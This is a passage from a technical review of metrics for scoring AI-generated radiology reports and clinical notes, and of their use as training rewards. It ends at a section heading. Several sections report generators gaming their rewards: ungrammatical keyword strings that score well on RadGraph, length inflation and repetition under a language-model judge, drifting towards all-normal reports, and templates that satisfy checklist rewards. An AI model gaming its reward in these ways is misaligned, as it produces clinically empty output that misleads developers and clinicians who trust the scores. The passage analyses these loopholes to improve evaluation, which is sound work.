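The team dropped "Pleural Other" and "Support Devices" as ambiguous, and enlarged cardiomediastinum, lung lesions and fractures as too rare. For the Rhode Island data, consolidation was also excluded. The factual F1 therefore does not measure how training affected the reporting of fractures and lung nodules. Among the nine observations left in the Stanford data, the combined reward raised the F1 for pneumothorax by 0.134 but left the F1 for pneumonia almost unchanged. When the team retrained from a different random starting point, the overall gain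 was about the same but came from different observations.

Two board-certified radiologists then compared summaries for 50 Stanford cases. For each case, they saw the findings section and three unlabelled summaries in random order: one by a human, one from the baseline, and one from the system trained on both rewards. The table shows how often the trained system's summary won, tied or lost.

| Comparison | Won | Tied | Lost |
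|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness and completeness, against the baseline | 31% | 55% | 14% |
| Fluency, against the baseline | 7% | 60% | 33% |
| Overall quality, against the baseline | 48% | 24% | 28% |
| Correctness and completeness, against the human | 23% | 49% | 28% |
| Fluency, against the human | 17% | 54% | 29% |
| Overall quality, against the human | 44% | 17% | 39% |

Correctness improved over the baseline, but fluency fell. This may partly be because the trained system used fewer safe stock phrases, which read smoothly even when they leave out the important findings. On the Stanford validation reports, "no significant interval change" appeared in 34% of the baseline's summaries, 24% of the trained system's and 17% of the human ones.

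This is the best evidence from human evaluation for a label reward among these studies, but it does not isolate the effect of the labels. The radiologists did not see summaries from the system trained on ROUGE-L alone, which had achieved most of the gain in factual F1, so they may have been responding to an improvement that either reward would have produced.

### Rewards without a fixed list

Delbrouck and colleagues based the reward on the terms and links that RadGraph extracts instead of the 14 labels. Their most successful version compared the terms in the generated and reference reports, their assertion status, and whether each was linked to another term. CheXbert F1 on the five common observations rose from 0.448 to 0.622, although the reward did not use CheXbert. On Open-I, which they used only for testing, it rose from 0.331 to 0.491.

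Delbrouck and colleagues warn that a reward based only on terms encourages ungrammatical strings such as "left lower right base uper opacities pleural cardiopulmonary cardiopulmonary atelectasis". To prevent this, they gave RadGraph and BERTScore equal weight in the reward and added a little ordinary training. The gain in CheXbert F1 therefore can't be attributed to RadGraph alone.

The trained system also lost the ability to express uncertainty. It correctly reproduced none of the observations that the reference reports marked as uncertain, and it turned 30% of the words for them into definite statements that something was present or absent. Two radiologists still preferred its reports, on average, to those of another team's earlier system, trained with an entity-based reward. They did not compare its reports with those of a system trained on the 14 labels.

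*REVA-PO* (Guo, Tahir and Wang, 2026) gives an example of the same loophole. The reference report describes clear lungs, a heart of normal size and intact bones, with no effusion or pneumonia. A fluent paraphrase has a RadGraph F1 of 0.500, while a jumble of repeated words that begins "lungs lungs clear clear" reaches 0.750. BLEU ranks the two correctly, with 0.167 for the paraphrase and 0.029 for the jumble, because it compares word sequences and is therefore sensitive to word order.

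Language-model judges can be exploited in a different way, with longer and more repetitive reports. *CheXalign* (Hein, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used GREEN, a language-model judge that checks for clinically significant errors, to pick the best and worst of four generated reports for each X-ray, then trained the generator to prefer the best. In the most extreme case, the average report grew from 55.8 to 140.2 words, while the radiologists' reports averaged 58.4. Most of the added text repeated earlier statements, word for word or in meaning.

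The reports that GREEN had picked and rejected differed in average length by only 6.9%, so training seems to have greatly amplified a small bias. Hein and colleagues responded with a length-controlled score:

length-controlled GREEN = GREEN / max(candidate length / reference length, 1).

A report twice as long as its reference thus keeps half its score. The researchers used this score to choose among training settings and did not retrain with it. The average length fell to 68.7 words for the training method that had produced the longest reports.

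A label score would not have detected the repetition, because mentioning the same effusion twice does not change the label. Liu and colleagues had found the same problem in their own system, and deleted duplicate sentences from its reports before scoring them.

Hein and colleagues used CheXbert as an independent check on systems trained with two other metrics, BERTScore and GREEN. For their weaker starting system, training with BERTScore unexpectedly gave a higher CheXbert F1 than training with GREEN, although BERTScore needs less computation and is not specific to medicine. A radiologist who examined three cases in detail leaned towards the reports from the system trained with GREEN. Three cases are too few to settle which is better, but they suggest that a higher CheXbert F1 need not mean a better report.

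The table lists the label scores of systems trained with rewards that did not include the labels. The studies average F1 over different observations, so the two figures within the same row are comparable, but figures from different rows are not.

| Study | Reward | Label F1 before | Label F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | ROUGE-L | 0.559 | 0.632 |
| Delbrouck and colleagues | RadGraph and BERTScore | 0.448 | 0.622 |
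| Hein and colleagues | BERTScore | 0.509 | 0.580 |
| Hein and colleagues | GREEN | 0.509 | 0.550 |
| Guo and colleagues | BLEU-4 | 0.474 | 0.506 |

Word overlap is a poor measure of a single report's quality, yet using it as a reward improved the label scores. To find out why, Guo and colleagues generated four reports for each of 2,130 X-rays and compared their BLEU-4 and CheXpert F1 scores. Before reinforcement learning, the two scores agreed 76% of the time on whether a report was better or worse than its group's average, and they ranked the same report highest for 62% of the X-rays. All four reports describe the same patient, so the differences in length and difficulty that distort comparisons between patients matter much less.

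If a system's label score rises after training with the labels as a reward, that doesn't show the labels were needed to raise it. A fair test compares the system with the same one trained on a different reward, as Zhang and colleagues did.

### Label rewards in 2025 and 2026

Newer studies disagree on whether the label score works as a reward on its own. When Guo and colleagues used CheXpert F1, training collapsed early every time. They attribute this to the score's large variation among reports for the same X-ray. That explanation seems incomplete. Their method divides the rewards for each group of reports by the group's standard deviation, so a wide spread alone should not make the updates larger. The score's coarseness may matter more, since a small change in wording can flip a label and move a report from the bottom of its group to the top.

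Using CheXbert F1 as the only reward does not inevitably cause collapse. In *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained with that reward alone in a first phase, then added a small BLEU-2 reward in a second phase to improve fluency. They reached an F1 of 0.516 on the Boston collection while using only 20% of the training examples for reinforcement learning.

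Their method uses CheXbert at nearly every stage. To select training examples, they generated ten reports for each X-ray and favoured X-rays whose reports varied most in their CheXbert labels. They then used CheXbert to compute the reward. In one version, they also used its gradients to find the words that most affected the correct labels, and gave those words more of the credit. This version puts the labeller's differentiability to practical use, but within reinforcement learning rather than as a replacement for it.

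The extra credit goes to words such as "effusion", with little or none for words that do not affect the 14 labels. Because CheXbert also produces the final F1, the 0.516 measures how well the system does on CheXbert's labels, which is not quite the same as how well it describes the patient.

*EditGRPO* (Zhang, Malon and colleagues, 2025) provides a more independent test because it used GREEN for evaluation but not in the reward. The reward was the sum of CheXbert micro F1-14, RadGraph F1 and RaTEScore, which compares medical terms by similarity of meaning.

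They describe a shortcut similar to the one in Liu and colleagues' results. Most examinations are normal, so a generator can get a good average reward by reporting every chest as normal. Without prior training on reference reports, their generator drifted towards normal reports and reached an F1-14 of only 0.138. They therefore trained it on those reference reports first. They also replaced half of each group of sampled reports with edited copies, in which a program had corrected wrong sentences or added missing ones from the reference.

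The table compares the resulting system with one that had only ordinary training, on four collections.

| Collection | F1-14 (rewarded), before | F1-14, after | GREEN (not rewarded), before | GREEN, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (Boston) | 0.514 | 0.559 | 0.358 | 0.383 |
| ReXGradient | 0.404 | 0.406 | 0.443 | 0.476 |
| Open-I | 0.525 | 0.512 | 0.581 | 0.652 |
| PadChest-GR | 0.453 | 0.461 | 0.262 | 0.268 |

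GREEN rose on all four, though not significantly on PadChest-GR, which suggests that the reports improved in ways the reward had not measured directly. But the gains in GREEN did not correspond to gains in the label score, and the largest was on Open-I, where the label score fell. The edited reports and the other two rewards probably account for much of the improvement. RadGraph F1 was part of the reward but fell from 0.294 to 0.284 on the Boston reports, a difference that could be chance.

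A smaller experiment isolates the label reward better. On Open-I, without the edited reports, training on RadGraph and RaTEScore alone lowered the macro F1-14 from 0.053 to 0.036. In this single comparison, adding the label reward raised it to 0.061 but improved no other score that the team measured, and RadGraph F1, RaTEScore and GREEN fell slightly.

Some developers have moved to even simpler rewards. *DobicVLM* (2026) gives 30% of the reward for the correct section headings, 30% for mentioning the terms on an anatomical checklist, 35% for ROUGE-L on the impression and 5% for an acceptable length. A fixed template of acceptable length with the right headings and every checklist term could earn 0.65 out of 1, whatever the X-ray shows. *SDR* (2026) instead proposes a continuous reward that treats a report's findings as an unordered set, since their order has little clinical meaning.

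GREEN is not tied to the 14 observations, so it comes closest to measuring other findings in these experiments. Zhang, Malon and colleagues also ran MAIRA-2, a larger report-writing system, on the same Boston test reports. MAIRA-2 scored lower than their own system on F1-14 (0.515 against 0.559) but higher on GREEN (0.504 against 0.383). A developer who chose by the label score would pick the system with the much lower GREEN score.

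## Tests on other hospitals, languages and body parts

A labeller can fail on unfamiliar text because it misses local wording, was built for another language, or lacks labels for the findings that matter. Developers have dealt with wording and language by writing new phrase lists or building new labellers, while keeping the 14 observations. For CT scans they have had to replace the list of observations, and scores based on different lists are not comparable.

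### New wording in the same kind of report

Zhang and colleagues found that the CheXpert labeller is less accurate even when moved from a report's impression to its findings section. They also measured how much the two sections differ in style. They trained a language model on about 222,000 impressions from Stanford and Rhode Island, then calculated its perplexity on other texts, which is lower when the wording is closer to the training text. At Stanford, the perplexity was 6.7 for human-written impressions and 9.9 to 10.8 for summaries made of sentences copied from the findings. At Rhode Island, it was 5.5 for impressions and 36.9 to 40.9 for copied sentences.

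Both sections use the same language and the same 14 observations, so differences in wording are the likely cause of the lower accuracy. Wording also differs between hospitals, which probably contributed to the labeller's lower accuracy in Boston.

In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested their report-writing system, Janus-Pro-CXR, on 1,240 X-rays from 27 Chinese hospitals as well as on Boston data. CheXbert's performance varied on the Chinese collection, so they built another labeller from DeepSeek, a large language model. CheXbert was trained on English reports written in the United States, so the variation could come from language, translation or local reporting style.

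The Chinese reports are scored on the same 14 observations as the Boston reports, but their F1-5 covers support devices, pleural effusion, lung opacity, pneumonia and lung lesions. Only pleural effusion is also in the usual F1-5, which is used for the Boston reports. A different program labels the Chinese reports, too, so a system's two F1-5 values measure largely different things.

### A new language

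The best-documented move to another language is a German version of the CheXpert labeller. Wollek, Hyska and colleagues (2023), in *German CheXpert Chest X-Ray Radiology Report Labeler*, kept the 14 observations and the labeller's three stages. They had to rewrite most of what lies inside those stages:

- Two radiologists compiled new phrase lists in German.
- Each observation received separate lists for present, absent and uncertain, because German radiologists often report a normal result without a negating word, as in "Herz normal groß" (heart of normal size).
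- A modified German version of NegEx replaced the English grammar rules. In the 2024 journal version, it checks up to 15 words on either side of a mention.
- Uncertainty overrides negation, so that "wahrscheinlich kein" (probably no) counts as uncertain.

A first-year radiology resident, initially supervised by an experienced radiologist, labelled 1,086 reports from a Munich hospital. The team used 186 for development and 900 for testing. The table compares the results with those of the original labeller at Stanford. The Munich figures are averages of the published values for each observation, excluding "No Finding".

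| Task | Stanford, average F1 | Munich, average F1 | Munich, published range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention | 0.948 | 0.91 | 0.800 to 0.995 |
| Negation | 0.899 | 0.84 | 0.624 to 0.981 |
| Uncertainty | 0.770 | 0.55 | 0.353 to 0.725 |

The published range for uncertainty omits "Pleural Other", whose precision and recall imply an F1 of 0.80. As in Boston, detection of mentions transfers well, but detection of uncertainty transfers badly. A new language therefore need not reduce accuracy more than a new hospital does, if someone rewrites the phrases and rules. But the team tuned the lists on reports from the same hospital where they tested them, so the results may not hold elsewhere in Germany.

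Cardiomegaly, or an enlarged heart, caused the most problems. Even with the extra phrase lists, the labeller found only 53% of the statements that the heart was not enlarged. The resident marked cardiomegaly as present in 166 of the 900 reports and as uncertain in 338, so counting "uncertain" as present would triple the number of positive reports. At Stanford, doing the same increases the number by less than a third.

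The low mention F1 for "No Finding" (0.238) is probably an artefact of how the test counts mentions. The program marks "No Finding" as present or absent in every report, and the test counts both as mentions. The resident recorded "No Finding" in only 121 reports, so nearly all the others counted as false detections.

For pneumothorax, Wollek and colleagues also had labels based on the X-rays and the patients' histories. Across 6,434 X-rays, the labels extracted from the reports correctly identified 99.7% of the cases with pneumothorax and 99.1% of those without it. The collection contained no inconclusive cases, which made the task easier.

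### A new body part

The 14 observations don't work for head CT reports, no matter how accurately the labeller reads the text. The table applies the CheXpert rules to four findings. The first three appear in reports from BrainGPT, a brain CT system, which Li, Chang and colleagues (2024) published in their paper on the system, *Towards a Holistic Framework for Multimodal Large Language Models*.

| Finding | Likely label | Consequence |
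|---|---|---|
| Chronic subdural haematoma (blood between the brain and the skull) | None | The bleeding has no effect on the score |
| Haemorrhage inside the brain's ventricles | None | The bleeding has no effect on the score |
| Subdural effusion (fluid between the brain and the skull) | "Pleural Effusion" present | Fluid in the head counts as fluid in the chest |
| Skull fracture | "Fracture" present | Correct, but the label does not name the bone |

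The third label is likely, because the labeller matches the word "effusion" on its own, as it did with the Stanford report in the worked example.

A head CT report that describes only a subdural haematoma counts as "No Finding", just like a chest report that describes only a hiatal hernia. A candidate report that misses the haematoma and calls the brain normal therefore matches it on all 14 observations, even though the bleeding may need surgery. CheXbert's labels for the haematoma report are harder to predict.

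An abdominal CT report may produce a few CheXpert labels, because the scan usually includes the bottom of the lungs and the radiologist may mention an effusion or atelectasis there. The score would then depend on those lung findings and ignore the liver, kidneys and bowel. Corbière and colleagues, who built the test collection MetricEval-BodyCT from chest and abdominal CT reports, note that such reports are longer than chest X-ray reports and contain many measurements, which presence labels cannot record.

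### Eighteen labels for chest CT

Chest CT covers the same organs as a chest X-ray but shows much more detail, and developers drew up a new list of labels for it too. In *Generalist foundation models from a multimodal dataset for 3D computed tomography*, Hamamci, Er and colleagues (2026) released CT-RATE, which contains 25,692 chest CT scans and their reports from a hospital in Istanbul. They chose 18 abnormalities, including three that have no entry of their own among CheXpert's 14 labels: coronary artery calcification, enlarged lymph nodes and hiatal hernia.

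The team labelled 1,000 reports by hand and used 800 of them to train RadBERT, a network pretrained on radiology text. RadBERT then labelled the other 24,692 reports. It treats any abnormality that a report does not mention as absent. The original reports were in Turkish. The team translated them with Google Translate rather than build a Turkish labeller, and bilingual final-year medical students corrected every translation.

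The F1 over these 18 labels is the most established measure in studies that use CT-RATE, according to *RadAgent* (2026). The list is short compared with what radiologists write. *Positive, Negative, or Unmentioned* (2026) counted 105,907 distinct phrasings in a collection of chest CT reports, which a language model reduced to 5,981 combinations of an organ and a finding. The model's output contradicted only 1.8% of the positive CT-RATE labels it was compared with, and most of the contradictions concerned enlarged lymph nodes. But programs produced both sets of labels, so the two sets could share some errors.

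### The CRG score

Hamamci, Er and colleagues (2025), in *CRG Score*, proposed another way to combine the 18 labels. They wanted a score that a system could not raise by calling every scan normal or by listing every abnormality. Let *T* be the total number of labels in the test set and *A* the number that are positive in the references. Each true positive earns *w* points, each false negative costs *w* points and each false positive costs 1 point:

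*s* = *w*·TP - *w*·FN - FP.

An empty report for every scan gives *s* = -*wA*. Listing every abnormality for every scan gives *s* = *wA* - (*T* - *A*). Setting the two equal gives

*w* = (*T* - *A*) / (2*A*).

The highest possible value of *s* is *S* = *wA*, and the final score is

CRG = *S* / (2*S* - *s*).

A perfect system scores 1, and both trivial systems score 1/3. The formula becomes simpler when written in terms of sensitivity (the share of abnormalities that the system reports) and specificity (the share of absent abnormalities that it does not report):

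CRG = 1 / (5 - 2 × (sensitivity + specificity)).

CRG therefore contains the same information as the sum of sensitivity and specificity, both pooled over all labels. For a given sensitivity and specificity, it does not depend on how common the abnormalities are.

CRG also changes how probable a disease must be before mentioning it raises a system's expected score. Under the reward that Liu and colleagues used for chest X-rays, this threshold was one half. Under CRG it is *A*/*T*, the average rate of positive labels, which is 19% in the CT-RATE test set. CRG therefore encourages a system to report much less certain findings there.

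The table shows the published results for four report-writing systems, with a calculated row for a system that calls every scan normal.

| System | Accuracy | F1 | CRG | ROUGE-L | GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always normal | 0.807 | 0 | 0.333 | – | – |
| RadFM | 0.786 | 0.059 | 0.335 | 0.042 | 0.018 |
| Merlin | 0.787 | 0.160 | 0.352 | 0.204 | 0.216 |
| CT2Rep | 0.812 | 0.160 | 0.359 | 0.362 | 0.487 |
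| CT-CHAT | 0.791 | 0.184 | 0.368 | 0.326 | 0.436 |

Three of the four systems are less accurate than a baseline that always outputs "normal". All four score slightly higher than the baseline on CRG. CT-CHAT, the best of them, reported 2,224 of the 10,535 abnormalities and added 3,081 false ones.

F1 and CRG rank CT-CHAT first, while ROUGE-L and GREEN rank CT2Rep first. When three radiologists rated reports from CT-CHAT, CT2Rep and RadFM for the CT-RATE paper, they consistently preferred CT-CHAT's. Their preference supports the label scores, but the comparison covers only three systems, and the same group developed CT-CHAT, its labeller and CRG.

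*NV-Reason-CT* (2026) uses CRG and macro F1 as its two main clinical measures. As published, CRG uses only present-or-absent labels. Hamamci and colleagues suggest adding separate labels for features such as type and location, but did not test this.

### Keywords for brain CT

Li and colleagues argue that an uncategorised list of keywords may not transfer from one kind of scan to another. Their score for brain CT reports, FORTE, sorts keywords into four categories: degree (such as size or intensity), landmark (location), feature (the abnormality) and impression (the diagnosis). It recognises synonyms and calculates an F1 score for each category. The categories are meant to apply to any kind of scan, but each new kind would need its own keywords.

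The best version of BrainGPT had an average F1 of 0.576 over the four categories. This rose to 0.71 when the team removed negative statements from the reports. BrainGPT had included many more of these statements than radiologists do, and the four categories do not separate "haemorrhage" from "no haemorrhage". Removing them avoids that confusion, but the score then does not measure whether a report answered a doctor who ordered the scan to rule something out.

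FORTE records location and size, which the 14 labels omit. Because it lists them separately from the lesions they describe, a report that swaps the sides of two lesions can still contain all the right keywords. Li and colleagues found that FORTE's correlations with the older word-based scores were below 0.5. That shows FORTE measures something different, but not that it matches a radiologist's judgement more closely.

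### An ontology for head CT

*HeadCT-ONE* (Acosta, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses three ontologies, which are organised dictionaries of terms and the relations between them. They cover observations, anatomy and descriptors such as "acute" or "small". A program extracts the terms from each report, along with links between them such as "located at". It then replaces each term with an ontology entry, so that different wordings of a finding can match. The score is the mean of two F1 values, one for the terms and one for the links.

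This list is much longer than CheXpert's 14 labels but is still chosen in advance. The program matches each extracted observation or anatomy term to the ontology entry closest in meaning, so it may give an unlisted finding the name of a different one. The CheXpert labeller would have ignored that finding.

The team tested the score on 400 head CT reports from 20 sites. GPT-4o rewrote each report once without changing its meaning and several times with errors added. A good score should be much higher for the harmless rewrite than for those with errors.

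| Score | Harmless rewrite | Rewrite with errors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadGraph F1 | 0.426 | 0.341 | 0.085 |
| HeadCT-ONE without the ontology | 0.310 | 0.274 | 0.037 |
| HeadCT-ONE | 0.631 | 0.558 | 0.073 |
| GREEN | 0.820 | 0.639 | 0.182 |
| HeadCT-ONE, present observations only | 0.719 | 0.477 | 0.242 |

The ontology doubled the gap, but with equal weights HeadCT-ONE still did slightly worse than RadGraph F1. It overtook GREEN only when it was also restricted to observations reported as present. GREEN did well here despite being trained on chest X-ray reports. Hamamci and colleagues had concluded from their CT results that it transfers poorly, so the evidence is mixed.

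The choice of weights also determines which errors the score can detect, so a developer has to decide beforehand which errors matter most. Counting only present observations gave a gap of 0.251 for wrong observations but 0.062 for wrong anatomy. Counting only anatomy raised the gap for wrong anatomy to 0.138.

Weights can also reflect clinical severity, unlike the averages over the 14 labels. In one example, two reports share many findings but differ on haemorrhage. They score 0.82 when all present observations count and 0 when only haemorrhage counts.

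### Fifty-five labels for chest X-rays

A longer label list can also help with chest X-rays. Delbrouck, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation*, arranged 55 labels in a tree and trained the labeller SRR-BERT to assign them. A second version uses 25 broader categories from one level up the tree. The 55 labels include hernia and emphysema, which the original set lacks, and separate tension pneumothorax, an emergency, from simple pneumothorax. They also include acute clavicle fracture, so a score based on SRR-BERT could penalise the invented collarbone injury that the 14 labels missed in the worked example. The labels still don't record which side of the body a finding is on.

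SRR-BERT's scores are hard to convert into scores over the 14 observations because a label in either set can match several in the other. "Fracture" in the old set covers five kinds of fracture in the new one. The new label for hydropneumothorax (air and fluid together around the lung) fits both "Pneumothorax" and "Pleural Effusion" in the old set. Pneumonia is under consolidation in the tree, and consolidation is under lung opacity, so the new pneumonia label could match three old ones.

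Delbrouck and colleagues built two approximate conversions with help from a clinician, web sources and GPT-4o. They compared the labellers on sentences that radiologists had reviewed, using F1 values weighted by how often each label occurs. The same CheXbert model scored 0.65 with the conversion from the 55 labels and 0.50 with the one from the 25 categories. SRR-BERT scored 0.84 and 0.86.

Those sentences gave SRR-BERT an advantage because it had trained on text in the same format. On full reports, SRR-BERT scored lower than CheXbert with the first conversion (0.58 against 0.62) and higher with the second (0.70 against 0.56).

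Delbrouck and colleagues also used SRR-BERT to score three report-writing systems on 1,300 examinations from eight US states. Compared with the original test set, the label F1 for findings sections rose by 0.008 to 0.024, while ROUGE-L fell by about 0.03. But the label F1 for impressions fell by 0.13 to 0.18. Every report in the new set describes at least one abnormality, so the choice of cases, rather than the new hospitals, may explain some of these changes.

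### What a longer list costs

Each new list of labels needs its own labelled examples. Hamamci and colleagues labelled 1,000 reports for 18 abnormalities, and an earlier head CT labeller listed in *Machine-Learning-Based Multiple Abnormality Prediction with Large-Scale Chest Computed Tomography Volumes* (2020) used 1,004. For SRR-BERT, Delbrouck and colleagues had three GPT-4 models label about 1.5 million sentences and kept the labels that at least two of them agreed on. Five radiologists reviewed 1,609 of the sentences, and their labels matched the models' exactly in a reported 72% of cases, although the published count of matching sentences implies 83%. Language models make it practical to label examples for long lists, but a labeller trained on those examples also learns the models' mistakes.

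More labels also mean fewer examples of each. A test set of 1,000 reports contains about 10 cases of a finding present in 1% of reports. A labeller that truly catches 80% of such cases could easily show a recall anywhere from 0.55 to 1 on those 10. In the SRR-BERT test, three of the 55 labels accounted for 46% of all labels assigned. The F1 for badly placed central lines, which occurred 29 times, was only 0.19.

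Rare labels pull down the macro average and make it noisy. SRR-BERT's micro F1 was 0.84 over the 55 labels, but its macro F1 was 0.55. Splitting each label into present, absent and uncertain lowered the micro F1 only to 0.80, but lowered the macro F1 to 0.28. With 55 labels, one more correct answer on a finding that occurs twice raises the macro recall by 0.009, compared with about 0.0001 for simple pleural effusion, which occurred 174 times.

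Developers who want comparable results often have to shorten the longer label list. RAD-ChestCT, an American collection of chest CT scans, has 82 labels, but *RadAgent* used only the CT-RATE abnormalities when testing on it. Hamamci and colleagues did the same for their own system, but had to drop one of their 18 labels because RAD-ChestCT has no equivalent, and merge two kinds of calcification that it does not separate. Most of the 82 labels therefore had no effect on the score.

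## Matching open sets of medical concepts in general clinical notes

Zhang and colleagues chose radiology reports partly because they contain a fairly small range of facts, which makes automatic extraction practical. They wrote that extending the method to text on any subject was still an unsolved problem. General clinical notes, such as clinic visit records or hospital stay summaries, are closer to this unsolved case because they can mention any disease, drug or test.

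One way to score such notes is to replace the 14 observations with a medical dictionary of more than three million concepts and measure how many concepts the candidate shares with its reference. This can capture a hiatal hernia or a missing drug, which the 14 labels cannot. But extraction becomes much less reliable, and some of these scores ignore whether the text says a concept is present, absent or uncertain.

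### The scale of a hospital summary

In *What's in a Summary?*, Adams, Alsentzer and colleagues (2021) studied 109,726 admissions to a New York hospital. They compared the notes doctors wrote during each stay with the "Brief Hospital Course", the paragraph in the discharge note that explains what happened to the patient and why. On average, a stay produced about 19 notes totalling 11,800 words, and the paragraph had 262 words.

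The notes for one stay contained an average of 265 distinct medical entities (disorders, drugs, procedures and laboratory results), and the summary paragraph contained 26. Someone going through the notes in order would have to read about 80% of them to find every entity that the doctor later put in the summary.

A CheXpert-style label set could not cover general clinical notes, because its developers would need a label and a list of phrases for every condition and treatment that might bring someone to hospital.

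### The UMLS and concept matching

The dictionary is the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which the US National Library of Medicine maintains. It combines many specialised vocabularies, including SNOMED CT for clinical terms and RxNorm for drugs. Terms with the same meaning share one concept identifier, so "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" count as the same concept. Each concept belongs to a broad semantic group, such as disorders, anatomy or procedures.

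Concept matching takes five steps:

1. An extraction program compares the phrases in a note with the names in the dictionary.
2. It replaces each phrase that matches with the identifier of the concept.
3. It discards concepts outside the semantic groups that the developers have chosen.
4. It removes duplicates, which leaves one set of concepts for the note.
5. After the program has done this for both notes, the score compares the two sets.

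If *R* is the set of concepts in the reference and *S* the set in the candidate, then

concept F1 = 2|*R* ∩ *S*| / (|*R*| + |*S*|),

where |*R*| is the number of concepts in *R* and *R* ∩ *S* contains the concepts that appear in both. Concepts that neither note mentions have no effect.

The sets also include concepts that the text denies, so a candidate that repeats the reference's "no pneumothorax" gains a match under concept F1. It gains nothing under most label scores, because they merge "absent" with "not mentioned".

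### Concept F1 and negation F1

Joshi, Katariya and colleagues (2020), in *Dr. Summarize*, used concept F1 to test programs that summarise online chats between doctors and patients. Each test item was a short exchange, from one question by the doctor to the next. They pooled the counts over all test items, so their concept F1 is a micro average.

They added a separate *negation F1*, which measures whether the candidate summary denies the right concepts among those it mentions. NegEx, a program that looks for negating words, decides which concepts each summary denies. If a candidate leaves out a denied symptom altogether, its concept F1 falls but its negation F1 does not.

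Suppose a reference note describes a patient who has diabetes, has no chest pain and takes metformin, a diabetes drug. The candidate note is the same except that the patient has chest pain. Both notes contain the same three concepts, so concept F1 is 1.0, although only two of the three statements agree.

The table adds other candidates. In the last column, a match requires both the concept and its status (present, absent or uncertain) to agree.

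| Candidate | Concept F1 | Negation F1 | F1 for concept and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the reference | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Chest pain affirmed instead of denied | 1.00 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Denial of chest pain left out | 0.80 | – | 0.80 |
| Kidney failure invented, the rest copied | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Diabetes attributed to the patient's mother | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Metformin described as stopped | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

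Negation F1 catches the false claim of chest pain. Both it and the stricter F1 miss the last two errors, because the words "mother" and "stopped" don't change the concept or its status.

The scores also don't reflect clinical importance, because every concept counts equally, just as every label does in a micro average. Inventing kidney failure, which can make metformin unsafe, lowers the scores less than leaving out that the patient denies chest pain.

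Joshi and colleagues give a real example of a summary that mentions the right concepts but gets the meaning wrong. A patient had taken isotretinoin for acne, had stopped five months earlier, and took nothing for bradycardia (a slow heartbeat). The baseline system mentioned all three concepts but wrote that the patient was "off of bradycardia for last 5 months". Another system mentioned only acne and isotretinoin, but described both correctly.

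Two doctors then compared summaries from three modified systems with those from the baseline, without knowing which system wrote each summary. The table omits cases in which they judged both summaries good or neither good.

| System | Concept F1 | Negation F1 | Doctors preferred it | Doctors preferred the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.691 | 0.701 | – | – |
| Copies more from the chat | 0.728 | 0.673 | 37.1% | 18.5% |
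| Also attends to negating words | 0.709 | 0.722 | 37.7% | 22.7% |
| Also has a separate output for "no" and attends to medical concepts | 0.706 | 0.780 | 26.9% | 25.7% |

Concept F1 ranks the four systems in the same order as the doctors' net preferences, while negation F1 ranks them almost in reverse. This is only weak support for concept F1, because some of the differences are smaller than the published margins of up to 0.022. Doctors may still care about negation, since the system with the best negation F1 wrote less coherent sentences, which probably lost it votes.

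### MEDCON

Yim, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *ACI-BENCH*, introduced the concept score MEDCON along with 207 role-played conversations between doctors and patients, each with a clinical note. MEDCON extracts concepts with QuickUMLS, which searches a text for strings that match names in the UMLS. It then calculates F1 between the concepts in the generated note and those in the reference note. It keeps only concepts in these semantic groups: anatomy, chemicals and drugs, devices, disorders, genes and molecular sequences, phenomena, and physiology.

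Procedures are not on that list. If a doctor orders a shoulder MRI or refers the patient to physical therapy, leaving this out of a candidate note will probably lower its score little or not at all, even though the plan is one of the main parts of a visit note.

In a footnote comparing MEDCON with the CheXpert evaluation, Yim and colleagues explain that MEDCON's concepts go beyond 14 categories but have no weights or assertion status. MEDCON would therefore give the candidate with the false chest pain a perfect score if QuickUMLS recognised the concepts in both notes.

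The table shows results for complete notes on one test set of 40 visits.

| Candidate note | MEDCON | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-4 | 0.578 | 0.460 |
| Written by text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model | 0.572 | 0.431 |
| Full transcript of the conversation | 0.557 | 0.306 |
| Written by the best system trained on these notes | 0.482 | 0.486 |
| Another patient's note, from a similar conversation | 0.333 | 0.405 |

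(The paper's running text gives 0.333 as the MEDCON score of the copied transcript, but in its table that figure belongs to the other patient's note.)

Copying the transcript scores only 0.021 below GPT-4 and well above every system that Yim and colleagues trained for the task. A transcript mentions most of the concepts that belong in the note, and repeating a concept doesn't lower the score because each concept counts only once. The transcript also contains symptoms that the doctor asked about and the patient denied, and these count as matches regardless of the patient's answer. ROUGE-L separates the transcript from GPT-4's note much more clearly.

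Another patient's note scores 0.333 on MEDCON, higher than all four versions of LED, one of the kinds of system the team trained. Part of any MEDCON score therefore comes from concepts that appear in many visit notes.

Yim and colleagues calculate an overall score for each section of a note by averaging MEDCON, ROUGE, BERTScore and BLEURT, a neural network trained to rate how similar two texts are.

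### MIST and partial credit for related concepts

Exact matching gives no credit for a closely related concept. "Diabetes" and "type 2 diabetes" have different identifiers, so a note that uses the broader term instead of the narrower one counts as missing one concept and adding another. Ben Abacha, Michalopoulos and colleagues tried to solve this with a score called MIST in *An Investigation of Evaluation Metrics for Automated Medical Note Generation* (2023).

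They trained a model on the concepts of the UMLS and the relations between them, so that each concept *c* has a list of numbers *G*<sub>c</sub>, and related concepts tend to have similar lists. MIST looks up the most similar reference concept for each candidate concept and adds up the similarities. As published, the formula is

MIST = (1/|*R*|) Σ max cos(*G*<sub>c</sub>, *G*<sub>r</sub>),

where the sum runs over the concepts *c* in the candidate and the maximum is over the concepts *r* in the reference.

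MIST also ignores assertion status, so the candidate with the false chest pain scores (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1. Another weakness is that the formula divides by the number of concepts in the reference, however many the candidate contains. If the candidate also includes an invented kidney failure, and the nearest reference concept has a similarity of 0.4, the score rises to 3.4/3, or 1.13. The team describe MIST as oriented towards recall, but an ordinary recall measure would use the best match for each reference concept, so the invented condition would leave the score unchanged.

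### Statuses that clinical notes need

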